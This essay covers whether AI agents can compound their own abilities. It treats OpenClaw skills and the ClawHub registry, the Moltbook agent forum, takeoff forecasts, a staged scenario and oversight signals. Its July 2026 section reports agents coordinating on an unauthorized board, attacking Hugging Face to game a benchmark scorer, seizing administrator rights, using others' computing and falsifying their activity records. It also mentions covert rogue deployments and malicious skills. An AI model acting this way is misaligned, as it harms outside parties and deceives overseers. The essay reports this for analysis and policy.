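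The biologist is in a much weaker position. Suppose she spends two hours a week improving her system, and it saves her seven. If she puts one of those seven hours back into it, she does 50% more work on it. But nearly all of the system's improvement comes from new models that she rents. If her own work accounts for 2% of the improvement, k is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. If she puts all seven hours back and her work accounts for 20%, k rises to 0.7. This assumes that the ninth hour of work each week improves the system as much as the first, which is doubtful. She would also get no more biology done than she did without the system. Even with all seven hours put back, she would have to produce more than 29% of the improvement herself to push k above 1.

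A narrow agent inside an AI company has a better starting point because the company makes its own models, but one agent covers little of the work. Suppose researchers spend 5% of their time watching training runs, and an agent takes over that task entirely. They can then do about 5% more work, and even with the high-case values for everything else, k is about 0.02. On the same assumptions, a collection of such agents would need to free about 73% of the researchers' time to bring k to 1, after subtracting any time they spend checking the agents' work.

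## What deployed personal agents and groups of agents have done

Since early 2026, anyone with a little patience has been able to install an agent much like the biologist's. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer, uses a language model to reason, and acts through the owner's files, email, calendar and web accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, where its code is hosted. It was then the sixth most-starred project on the site, five months after its first code appeared. Like most personal agents, OpenClaw is usually narrow only in the jobs its owner gives it.

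### What changes while the model stays the same

An OpenClaw agent that has run for six months differs from a new one, most obviously in its memory, even if both use the same model. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes plain text files on the owner's disk: one for preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. A scheduled job called "dreaming" scores items from recent notes and copies those that keep proving relevant into the long-term file. Owners can also import memories from Codex or Claude Code.

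Most of this makes the agent fit its owner better. The biologist's agent would learn who her collaborators are and how long she likes her summaries, but it would not get better at statistics. A survey, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), similarly distinguishes personal agents, which track a user's changing preferences, from digital agents, which turn records of past work into reusable workflows.

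OpenClaw agents also do some of the second kind of learning, by writing skills. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves a procedure after difficult work that the owner is likely to repeat, and corrects a saved skill that has misled it. A background run also reviews longer conversations for anything else worth saving. By default the changes take effect at once, although the owner can undo them. Earlier versions showed the owner a draft first. In a post about that older design, OpenClaw explained that a bad skill may affect all later work of the same kind, whereas a user can ignore one bad answer. In Burtsev's terms, dropping the owner's review raises χ, the share of improvements that are put into use, but also lets more mistakes through.

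OpenClaw archives any learned skill that has gone unused for 30 days, which keeps the collection from growing forever. If an agent saves three skills a month and each stays in the collection for four months, the total settles at about twelve. OpenClaw also shortens very long skills, because the agent has to read a skill's main file every time it uses that skill.

Scheduled tasks give an agent more time to work. OpenClaw's template has the agent check email and the calendar periodically, and lets it tidy its memory and update documentation without asking. Running these tasks twice as often doesn't make the agent better at them, and the owner pays for every run. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who complained that an agent had used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour on jobs such as playing a song.

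Giving a model access to a user's accounts lets it do more good and more harm at the same level of skill. With the right passwords and keys, it can answer the biologist's email, order reagents or trade shares. *Value-Sensitive Delegation* found that some users worried about exposed files and hostile instructions hidden in messages, though one of its themes is harm that people feared rather than experienced.

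Finally, the agent can install skills that other people have written, mostly from a public registry called ClawHub. These can add real ability, such as a working method the model doesn't know. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent find and install further skills by itself. Because this skill helps the agent acquire more skills, its feedback factor is above zero, but it can only find skills that somebody has already made.

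Newer assistants have a similar design. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares OpenClaw with Fo, a consumer assistant that also works with email, the web and scheduled tasks. Fo has more tools, including a list of the user's unfinished tasks.

### Whether self-written skills help

Of these changes, self-written skills come closest to self-improvement. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, agents were also tested with skills they wrote themselves before each task, and their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some put effort into writing skills at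 the expense of the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

In finance, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found that self-written skills did no such harm but had almost no benefit, raising the average score from 0.366 to 0.371. Checked skills raised it to 0.528, and much of that gain came from tested programs for calculations, such as building a portfolio.

These results count less against OpenClaw because its agents write instructions after trying a task, when they have found out what works. An agent that writes them beforehand can only write down what its model already knows. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to OpenClaw's method in *Learning by Doing*. They work for Zep, a company that sells a skill-learning service for agents. A strong model attempted a set of tasks, Zep's software turned the verified attempts into skills,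 and three weaker models then did the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised the weaker models' success rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, mostly on tasks that the strong model had solved.

So skills can store what one model has worked out and pass it on to a cheaper one. This can save money on tokens, but it doesn't improve the strong model, and the main tests didn't cover new tasks. Results from ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, are better evidence for self-improvement. There, skills drawn from a small model's own runs produced at least as much improvement as earlier researchers had got by repeatedly retraining a model's weights.

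Experience can also make an agent worse. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that adding memories from new tasks consistently lowered performance on old ones, even though the model didn't change. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes saved skills that stop working after the task or the software changes, because agents reuse them without testing them again. OpenClaw's agents can repair a skill that gave them bad instructions, but only if they notice the problem.

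### Do improvements spread between agents?

Even small gains could add up if one agent's discoveries reached thousands of others. By default, though, only the OpenClaw agent that learned a skill can use it. According to *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide with the same title as OpenClaw's own page, the owner has to copy a skill into a shared folder before a second agent on the same computer can use it.

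Wider sharing of skills goes through the ClawHub registry, which grew very fast for a few months. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills there in March and 65,175 on 22 June, 91 days later. By 14 July there were 68,096, so growth had slowed from about 350 new skills a day to about 130. Like the spread of the Slammer worm, this was growth in numbers. The counts don't show that later skills were better or that earlier ones had helped anyone write them.

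Users and agents also have difficulty telling which skills are good. About 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and the most popular tenth accounted for 47% of downloads. About 85% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read contained signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network. The registry's security scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. In a small sample that people also reviewed, the best scanner flagged 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst flagged 22%.

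Malicious skills seem to be rare but effective. Chalef and colleagues cite one study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, about one in 630, and another in which attacks through skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models. Because skills can carry attacks as well as improvements, a careful owner will check them before installing them, which slows the spread of the good ones.

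Some developers want to automate the sharing. In *SkillClaw* (2026), a central program collects records of many users' sessions, revises a common set of skills and sends the new versions to every agent. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a repair to a shared skill reaches everyone who depends on it, and calls this a foundation for agents whose capabilities "compound". But a repair that reaches a thousand agents is still one improvement, and it compounds only if it helps those agents produce further repairs.

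*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether agents learn better when they can copy one another. In the first experiment, ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Some groups could see what a peer had just chosen and earned, but looking used tokens. With access to peers' results, a simple hand-written rule did better, but three language models earned 30% to 52% less per token, although only the largest drop was statistically clear.

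Copying was sensible. In 93% of comparable cases with the worst-performing model, the copied option was better than anything the agent had found by itself. But once the agents could see good options, they stopped looking for better ones, and some used up their tokens deciding whom to copy.

In the second experiment, the agents wrote, copied and revised skills. One model found useful skills somewhat sooner, and another used a third fewer tokens for learning. Neither model's group clearly beat the same number of agents working separately at the same total cost. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the group's first revisions.

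This matters for Burtsev's linked systems, such as those of the biologist and her colleague, whose gains kept growing only because they shared tools. If seeing the colleague's tools makes the biologist's agent explore less, each improvement might lead to only 0.3 more in her own system instead of 0.6. Adding the 0.5 in the colleague's system would give a total of 0.8, so the gains would die out even though both agents benefited from sharing.

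### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. For a few days it looked like a much larger test of what agents learn from each other. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, most of them running on OpenClaw. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

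People had produced much of the spectacle on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found the forum's database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Other investigators found that a person could post as any agent.

Li then tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An unattended OpenClaw agent wakes on a regular schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is imperfect evidence, because owners can schedule posts they wrote themselves, and an unattended agent's posts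 can be irregular if its computer is sometimes off.

Accounts conflict on how much the agents learned from each other. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) describes them teaching one another in concrete, traceable ways. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also found lively early exchanges, including warnings about malicious skills, but within three weeks most posts got no response. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, and found no lasting leaders or shared memory. So useful tips did appear on Moltbook, but little suggests that the community built on them. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

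### The July 2026 incident

Five months later, a far smaller group of agents did build on each other's work. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

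OpenAI had mistakenly set many of these agents exercises that were impossible to solve, so a general way to fool the automatic scorer would have helped all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, though nobody had given them a common plan.

Some agents became coordinators without being appointed. One said there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The agents developed conventions for claiming shared equipment and for telling each other to stop, though these sometimes failed and led to conflict. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than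 90% quickly joined it.

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Agents also improved one another's tools. They developed increasingly sophisticated ways to falsify parts of their own activity records, and about 7% of the agents in METR's data eventually used them.

Yet the group never found a general way past the scorer in the period METR studied. It spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

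The July group contrasts sharply with Moltbook, but the two differed in too many ways to identify the reason. The July agents shared a definite goal and worked continuously, whereas Moltbook's agents typically ran every few hours and had no particular goal. The July agents also used newer models, including an internal OpenAI model that the company describes as highly persistent.

The incident is weak evidence about agents with narrow abilities, because the agents ran on some of the most capable general models in existence, and a program that can only file notes could not have taken part. It is much more relevant to agents with narrow assignments, since each agent had a single exercise to complete and many recognized in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was not part of it. Neither the assignment nor the intended isolation prevented the attack. But the exercises did involve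 breaking into software, so a calendar agent would have to stray further from its task to do anything similar.

### Getting resources and keeping copies running

An agent that could pay for its own computing and start copies of itself could multiply without its owner's help. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report considered a related danger, "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that current agents can secretly start small rogue deployments, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation. This is a second-hand account of a 320-page document, and it concerns whether agents can avoid detection more than whether they can earn enough to pay for their computing.

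A personal agent's memory and skills are ordinary files, so they are easy to copy, but the copy still needs a computer and access to a model. If the original and the copy both use the biologist's account with the same supplier, she can stop both by cancelling one key. An agent that runs on a downloaded model can't be stopped this way, but somebody has to provide its hardware.

The July agents acquired resources by gaining administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems and using outside computing that someone else had rented. But they did not keep themselves running. Many runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and activity on the board fell sharply by the end of the next day. The written record survived the end of a run. The agent that started the board handed its research to a later agent with the same exercise, and that later agent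 became the main organizer. A project can therefore outlast the agents that work on it, as long as somebody keeps launching new ones.

### Has a personal agent compounded its own ability?

The nearest case in the published studies is *VisionClaw* (2026), which followed people who used an always-on agent through smart glasses. In the first days, they asked it about the weather, news and products. Weeks later, the agent was combining their calendars, email and laboratory notes into briefings before meetings. One participant had loaded years of old messages and could ask the agent when they had first met someone. *VisionClaw* calls this a "data network effect", because more use gives the agent more context and skills, which make it worth using more.

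That feedback loop made the agents more useful while it ran, but the gains came from the owners' data and new connections to their accounts. The study doesn't show that an agent with fifty skills wrote the fifty-first any better or faster. The loop probably also levels off for each person once the agent has most of the relevant records.

OpenClaw's agents can modify their own code, so the project's development could also show signs of self-improvement. Xiong and Zhang found that the number of monthly changes to the project rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. A surge in popularity explains the rise at least as well as self-improvement does, and the totals don't separate changes by people from changes by agents.

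No published case shows a deployed personal agent compounding its own ability, which agrees with the low estimate of the biologist's k, about 0.01. The agents have accumulated memories, tools, passwords and working hours, and there are many more of them than a year ago.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence, because hardly any public data could reveal one. OpenClaw records who changed which skill, when and why, but the record stays with the user's installation and holds only the latest 500 entries per agent. The makers of Fo's closest commercial rivals give outsiders no way to test those systems. Even ClawHub became harder to study while Xiong and Zhang were working, because its public code archive and the text of its comments disappeared. And if an agent did start improving quickly, its owner might well credit the supplier's latest model.

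A fairly cheap study could provide better evidence by comparing early and late versions of personal agents. Volunteers would save a copy of their agent every month for a year. Researchers would then run all the copies on the same model and check whether later copies built better tools, and whether the improvement grew from month to month. A longer laboratory run could allow the same comparison for self-rewriting agents.

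## Forecasts and a worked scenario of takeoff by narrow agents

The best-known forecast of a takeoff, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), gives personal assistants only a minor role. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. At the start, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Meanwhile, more specialized agents are changing the work of programmers and researchers with far less publicity. OpenBrain concentrates on these specialized agents because it wants AI that speeds up AI research.

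### From coder to researcher

OpenBrain's first important agent knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified problems extremely fast, but it does badly at long tasks that people find simple, such as playing an unfamiliar video game. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. With its help, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Over the course of 2027, its successors advance from automating all coding to being superintelligent.

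The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, defines the steps in between by what a company would give up for them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is an AI that the company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

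An automated coder can build any experiment a researcher asks for, but somebody still has to know which experiments are worth running. Forecasters call this judgement "research taste", and many think it is the main thing AI companies still need people for. If coding agents never acquired it, people would remain the bottleneck, and the takeoff in *AI 2027* would stall at the first step.

The group's dates have moved a lot. Kokotajlo has said that the group already expected somewhat later dates than 2027 when it published the scenario. At the end of 2025, its new model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised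 to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The biggest change followed METR's audit of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had given a chance of under 4% to that much acceleration by November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

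They reached these dates by several methods. Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of the methods rely on the same uncertain audit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A single report can shift these forecasts by years, and the next one may shift them again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary on the update, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. It describes such a system as able to "narrowly take over AI research".

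### The assumption that divides the forecasters

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

His main reason is a result in mathematics, where an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Patel quotes Ord's reply that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That is a serious gap in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things as well as settle conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model better, so persistent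 trial and error should be worth more to them than to mathematicians, even from an AI with little research taste.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects a narrow skill at AI research to produce broader AI, since methods of learning tend to carry over from one field to another. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it for translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images.

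The transformer is a fair example, but it is subject to selection bias, because inventions that only helped with translation are not famous. GPT-6 benefits from all these general methods and still can't do the video editing. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that much of the work in AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't game. Patel replied that some good measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. That measurement is hard to dispute, but a company could improve its model's score for years without learning whether the model had become better at editing video.

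Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an intelligence explosion is further away. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of one within three years at 10–20%. Patel summarizes this as around 20% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

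Erdil traced their disagreement to how much each believes in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company's computing power and supply of real-world data stay fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to do AI research, which produces better AI again. A believer expects this loop to improve efficiency by many factors of ten before it fizzles out, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that.

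*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the same loop, and about half of its simulations ended in an explosion. The paper attributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome to the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. Two well-informed people can therefore make very different forecasts because they disagree about that one poorly measured number. METR's audit doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it measured faster progress at a company that could keep adding computing power, while the assumption is about what would happen if the company couldn't.

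Opinions vary even more widely. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*), Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, gives a 1-in-3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

### What surveys of researchers add

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement, which the site defined as AI helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Playtech's Romanian report on the survey, about 26% thought this capability already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said never. The respondents probably disagreed about whether it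 already exists because they defined it differently, as "little human intervention" is vague.

A much larger survey was published in September 2026, but its 1,580 researchers had answered the questions in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 (the date was 2047 in the survey a year earlier). They gave a date of 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, can't fully explain the 56-year gap. It also thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

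*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise found researchers divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. These surveys strongly suggest that the field has no consensus, but they are poor evidence about when an explosion might happen.

### A scenario, stage 1: the assistant rewrites its scaffold

Unlike these forecasts, the following scenario starts with an assistant like the biologist's. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. "Ability" here means how many jobs of a fixed kind an assistant finishes per week to an acceptable standard, with today's level set at 1.

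In stage 1, the assistant rewrites its scaffold once a day. The first change makes it 20% better and each later change brings half as large a gain as the one before, so its ability approaches

1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.46.

Nearly all of this comes in the first week, after which ability is 1.45. The feedback factor is one half. Adding up the gains would give 40%, and the rest comes from compounding.

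The biologist still decides what the assistant should do and judges whether each change has helped. Only she has the gains, which are stored as files on her disk. If she gives a colleague a copy, the colleague immediately reaches 1.46 but goes no higher, because both rent the same model.

This stage ends on its own because the model is frozen and the assistant runs out of useful changes to make. An assistant that started with a very poor scaffold might gain much more than 46% first.

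### Stage 2: records of use train the next model

Now suppose the model's supplier trains a new model every six months on the records of users who consent. The new model can do by itself what the old one could do only with its improved scaffold, and another series of scaffold changes could add as much improvement as the first.

Each six-month cycle then multiplies ability by 1.46. After four cycles, or two years, the assistant is about 4.5 times as good as it was at the start. Its ability doubles every 11 months.

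Patel offers some indirect support for the idea that records could restore the whole gain every time. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first phase of training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and model-generated text. That makes repeated gains from data work believable, but filtering the web is different from learning to file notes. Also, once users accept nearly everything the assistant does, their records contain few corrections to learn from.

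The company's staff do most of the important work at this stage. They choose the records, remove private information and errors, run the training and decide when to release the model. Users supply the corrections. The assistants produce data but do not speed up the next model's development.

The company holds the gains, and its customers share in them while they pay. *AI 2027* assumes that rivals trail the leading company by three to nine months. In this scenario, a rival six months behind is one cycle behind, so the leader's model is 1.46 times as good as the rival's.

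Stage 2 is fast, but it isn't yet a takeoff in which gains feed further gains. Making the assistant 4.5 times as good at filing doesn't shorten the training cycle or increase the gain from each one. Growth depends on the company choosing to train again every six months, and it stops if the company runs short of money, useful records or reasons to continue.

### Stage 3: the cycles get shorter

In stage 3, agents help to produce the next model. They clean the records, write training code, watch the runs and carry out the tests, and each cycle takes 30% less time than the one before. The first lasts 6 months, the second 4.2 and the third 2.9. If this went on forever, the total would be

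6 + 4.2 + 2.94 + … = 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months.

Infinitely many cycles would fit into those 20 months, each multiplying ability by 1.46. By Ord's theorem this gives a vertical asymptote, and any minimum cycle length removes it. Suppose a cycle can't take less than a month. The first six cycles take 17.6 months, and every later one takes exactly one month. The table counts completed cycles only and sets ability at the start of stage 3 to 1:

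| Months since stage 3 began | Cycles stay at six months | Cycles shorten, no minimum | Cycles shorten, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 3.1 | infinite | 20 |
| 24 | 4.5 | – | 91 |
| 36 | 9.5 | – | 8,300 |

Ability is the same across the columns for the first ten months, and the figures still match at one year. With the one-month minimum, growth eventually becomes exponential, with a doubling time of about eight weeks.

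The result depends heavily on the minimum time a company needs to train, test and install a new model. With a minimum of three months, ability after two years is 9.5 instead of 91, and with a minimum of one week it is about 54,000. The first step in improving this scenario would be to find out what the minimum really is.

The other generous assumption is that every cycle brings the same gain. If ideas get harder to find, so that each cycle's growth, measured in doublings, is 10% smaller than the last, ability reaches about 15 after two years with the one-month minimum and never passes 43.

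The larger numbers also make no sense for the job that the scenario started with, because an assistant that filed a biologist's notes 91 times as fast would run out of notes to file. The numbers make more sense as a measure of research and engineering, which the agents must be good at for stage 3 to happen. The personal assistants supplied records and subscription fees in stage 2 and receive the improved models in stage 3, but other agents do the work that speeds up the cycle.

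People still set the goals, buy the chips and approve each model. If approval takes a week, it uses about 4% of a six-month cycle but nearly a quarter of a one-month cycle. A company in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the approval process or give it to an agent.

At this stage, a much larger share of the gains goes to one firm. In stage 2, a rival six months behind was one cycle behind. Once cycles last a month, the same rival is six cycles behind, and the leader's model is 9.5 times as good as the rival's. Ord warns that recursive improvement could widen the gap created by a few months' lead in this way and produce a winner-take-all contest. Shortages of chips or electricity, tests that can't be rushed, or a decision by the company or a government could stop the process.

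### Growth in numbers, and a slow rise across the economy

The staged scenario is about assistants that get better, but assistants could also become more numerous without improving. If the number of note-filing assistants doubled every month for a year, there would be 4,096 times as many, each still at 1.46. Their customers would get more filing done. Growth of this kind stops when customers or computers run out, much as the Slammer worm ran out of machines to infect.

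It matters more if the copies can do AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, since a company can run many copies of a system at once. Research output would grow less than the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, the value used earlier for this effect, 4,096 times as many researchers would do 64 times as much research. So a growing number of agents can start or contribute to a takeoff only if the agents can already do AI research.

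In the slowest scenario, users and assistants improve together across the whole economy. Suppose assistants get 3% better each year and people get 3% better at using them. Together they get about 6% more done each year, so their output doubles in 12 years. No single person or firm owns this growth, though early adopters get more of it. People do the work that assistants can't, and that work changes over time. Growth would slow if firms stopped reorganizing their work around the tools.

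Genewein and colleagues contrast explosive change over months with this possibility, in which AI is a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Many forecasters expect something close to the slow version. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post on an investment blog, summarizes Ezra Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, AI specialists, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. If AI progress is moderate, the respondents expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to economic growth. Even if progress is rapid, only the AI specialists expect growth above 4% a year. An extra 0.2 points a year would leave the economy 2% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be.

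These answers are about the economy, so they don't rule out a takeoff inside AI companies. Models could improve very quickly for a year before most firms changed anything. But a slow rise gives schools, courts and regulators time to learn from one set of mistakes before the next arrives, and the other two kinds of growth may not give them that time.

### When growth becomes dangerous

Growth rate is a worse guide to danger than whether people can still find out what a system does, and stop it, before something more capable replaces it. No particular rate marks the point where danger begins. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference between what AI can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap". They caution that a widening gap doesn't prove danger, since the safeguards may have started with a large margin, and that a constant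 gap may have been unsafe from the start.

Suppose an outside evaluator needs three months to test a model properly. In stage 2, the evaluator finishes with each model three months before the next one appears. With one-month cycles, three newer models exist by the time the report is ready, and the latest is 3.1 times as good as the one tested. Even an excellent evaluation would then describe a model that the company no longer uses. Ord similarly argues that large jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

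A system can be dangerous for reasons other than speed. The researcher Kaj Sotala has argued that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over people without surpassing them at everything. The right capability may be enough if people have no defence against it. Hacking is an obvious candidate.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give several examples of such a capability, including a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and a "transparent ocean", in which AI finds nuclear submarines that now deter an attack because nobody can locate them. A program that could only pick out submarines from sensor data could still upset the balance between nuclear powers. It might do so even before it worked, because a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the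 early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

An AI with one dangerous capability is a more convincing threat when someone else supplies the other skills it needs. To use a cyberweapon for its own purposes, an AI would have to choose targets, keep its access and recover when people fought back, which takes much more than hacking skill. A government or criminal group already has people who can do those things. An agent built on a general model may also be able to do them, even if its owner only ever asked it to look for software flaws. Sotala's argument therefore applies less to a narrow program acting alone than to one with capable users. It also applies to most agents that are narrow only in their assigned tasks.

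Great harm is also possible without a takeoff or a decisive advantage. Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if many people use them or if important decisions depend on them. For example, suppose 500 hospitals use the same program to calculate doses, and an update introduces an error for patients with weak kidneys. The program could harm patients at all of them, even though it has no goals and hasn't improved at anything. A doctor who made the same mistake would harm only her own patients, and colleagues might notice that her results were unusual. The program's error would be harder to detect by comparing hospitals, because they would all be making it at once.

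### Signs to watch for, and who could act on them

Each stage of the scenario would look different to an observer, and different people could slow it down:

| Stage | What an observer would see | Who could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffold rewriting | Gains on new tasks shrink from week to week | The user, by approving each change or making the scaffold read-only; the supplier, by limiting access |
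| 2. Training on records | A similar gain after every new model, at regular intervals | Users, by withholding their records; the company, by delaying training or release |
| 3. Shorter cycles | Less and less time between models, with no fall in the gain from each | The company, by pausing; governments, by inspecting and halting research; chip suppliers, by limiting sales |

In stage 1, the worrying result would be gains that didn't shrink. A user could check for this by setting aside some unfamiliar tasks and trying a few each month with the same model.

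Most signs of stage 3 appear inside companies. One is the share of AI research that agents do with only high-level supervision, which GovAI reports rose from 1% to 26% at Anthropic in five months. Another is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of a company's software engineers. Lifland and colleagues track how quickly the amount above 1 doubles, so a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1. Estimates of uplift often rely on engineers' self-reports. The time between finished models, and how much each improves on the last, would be harder to misjudge.

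Release dates alone could mislead outsiders, because a company could go through five cycles and release only one model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, and the public's understanding of what AI can do falls further and further behind.

In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed ways to deal with a possible intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the paper recommends that companies report in a standard form how much of their research they have automated. Independent inspectors could work permanently at the largest companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear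 power plants. The paper also calls for ways to halt particular AI research jobs in data centres, and for emergency plans.

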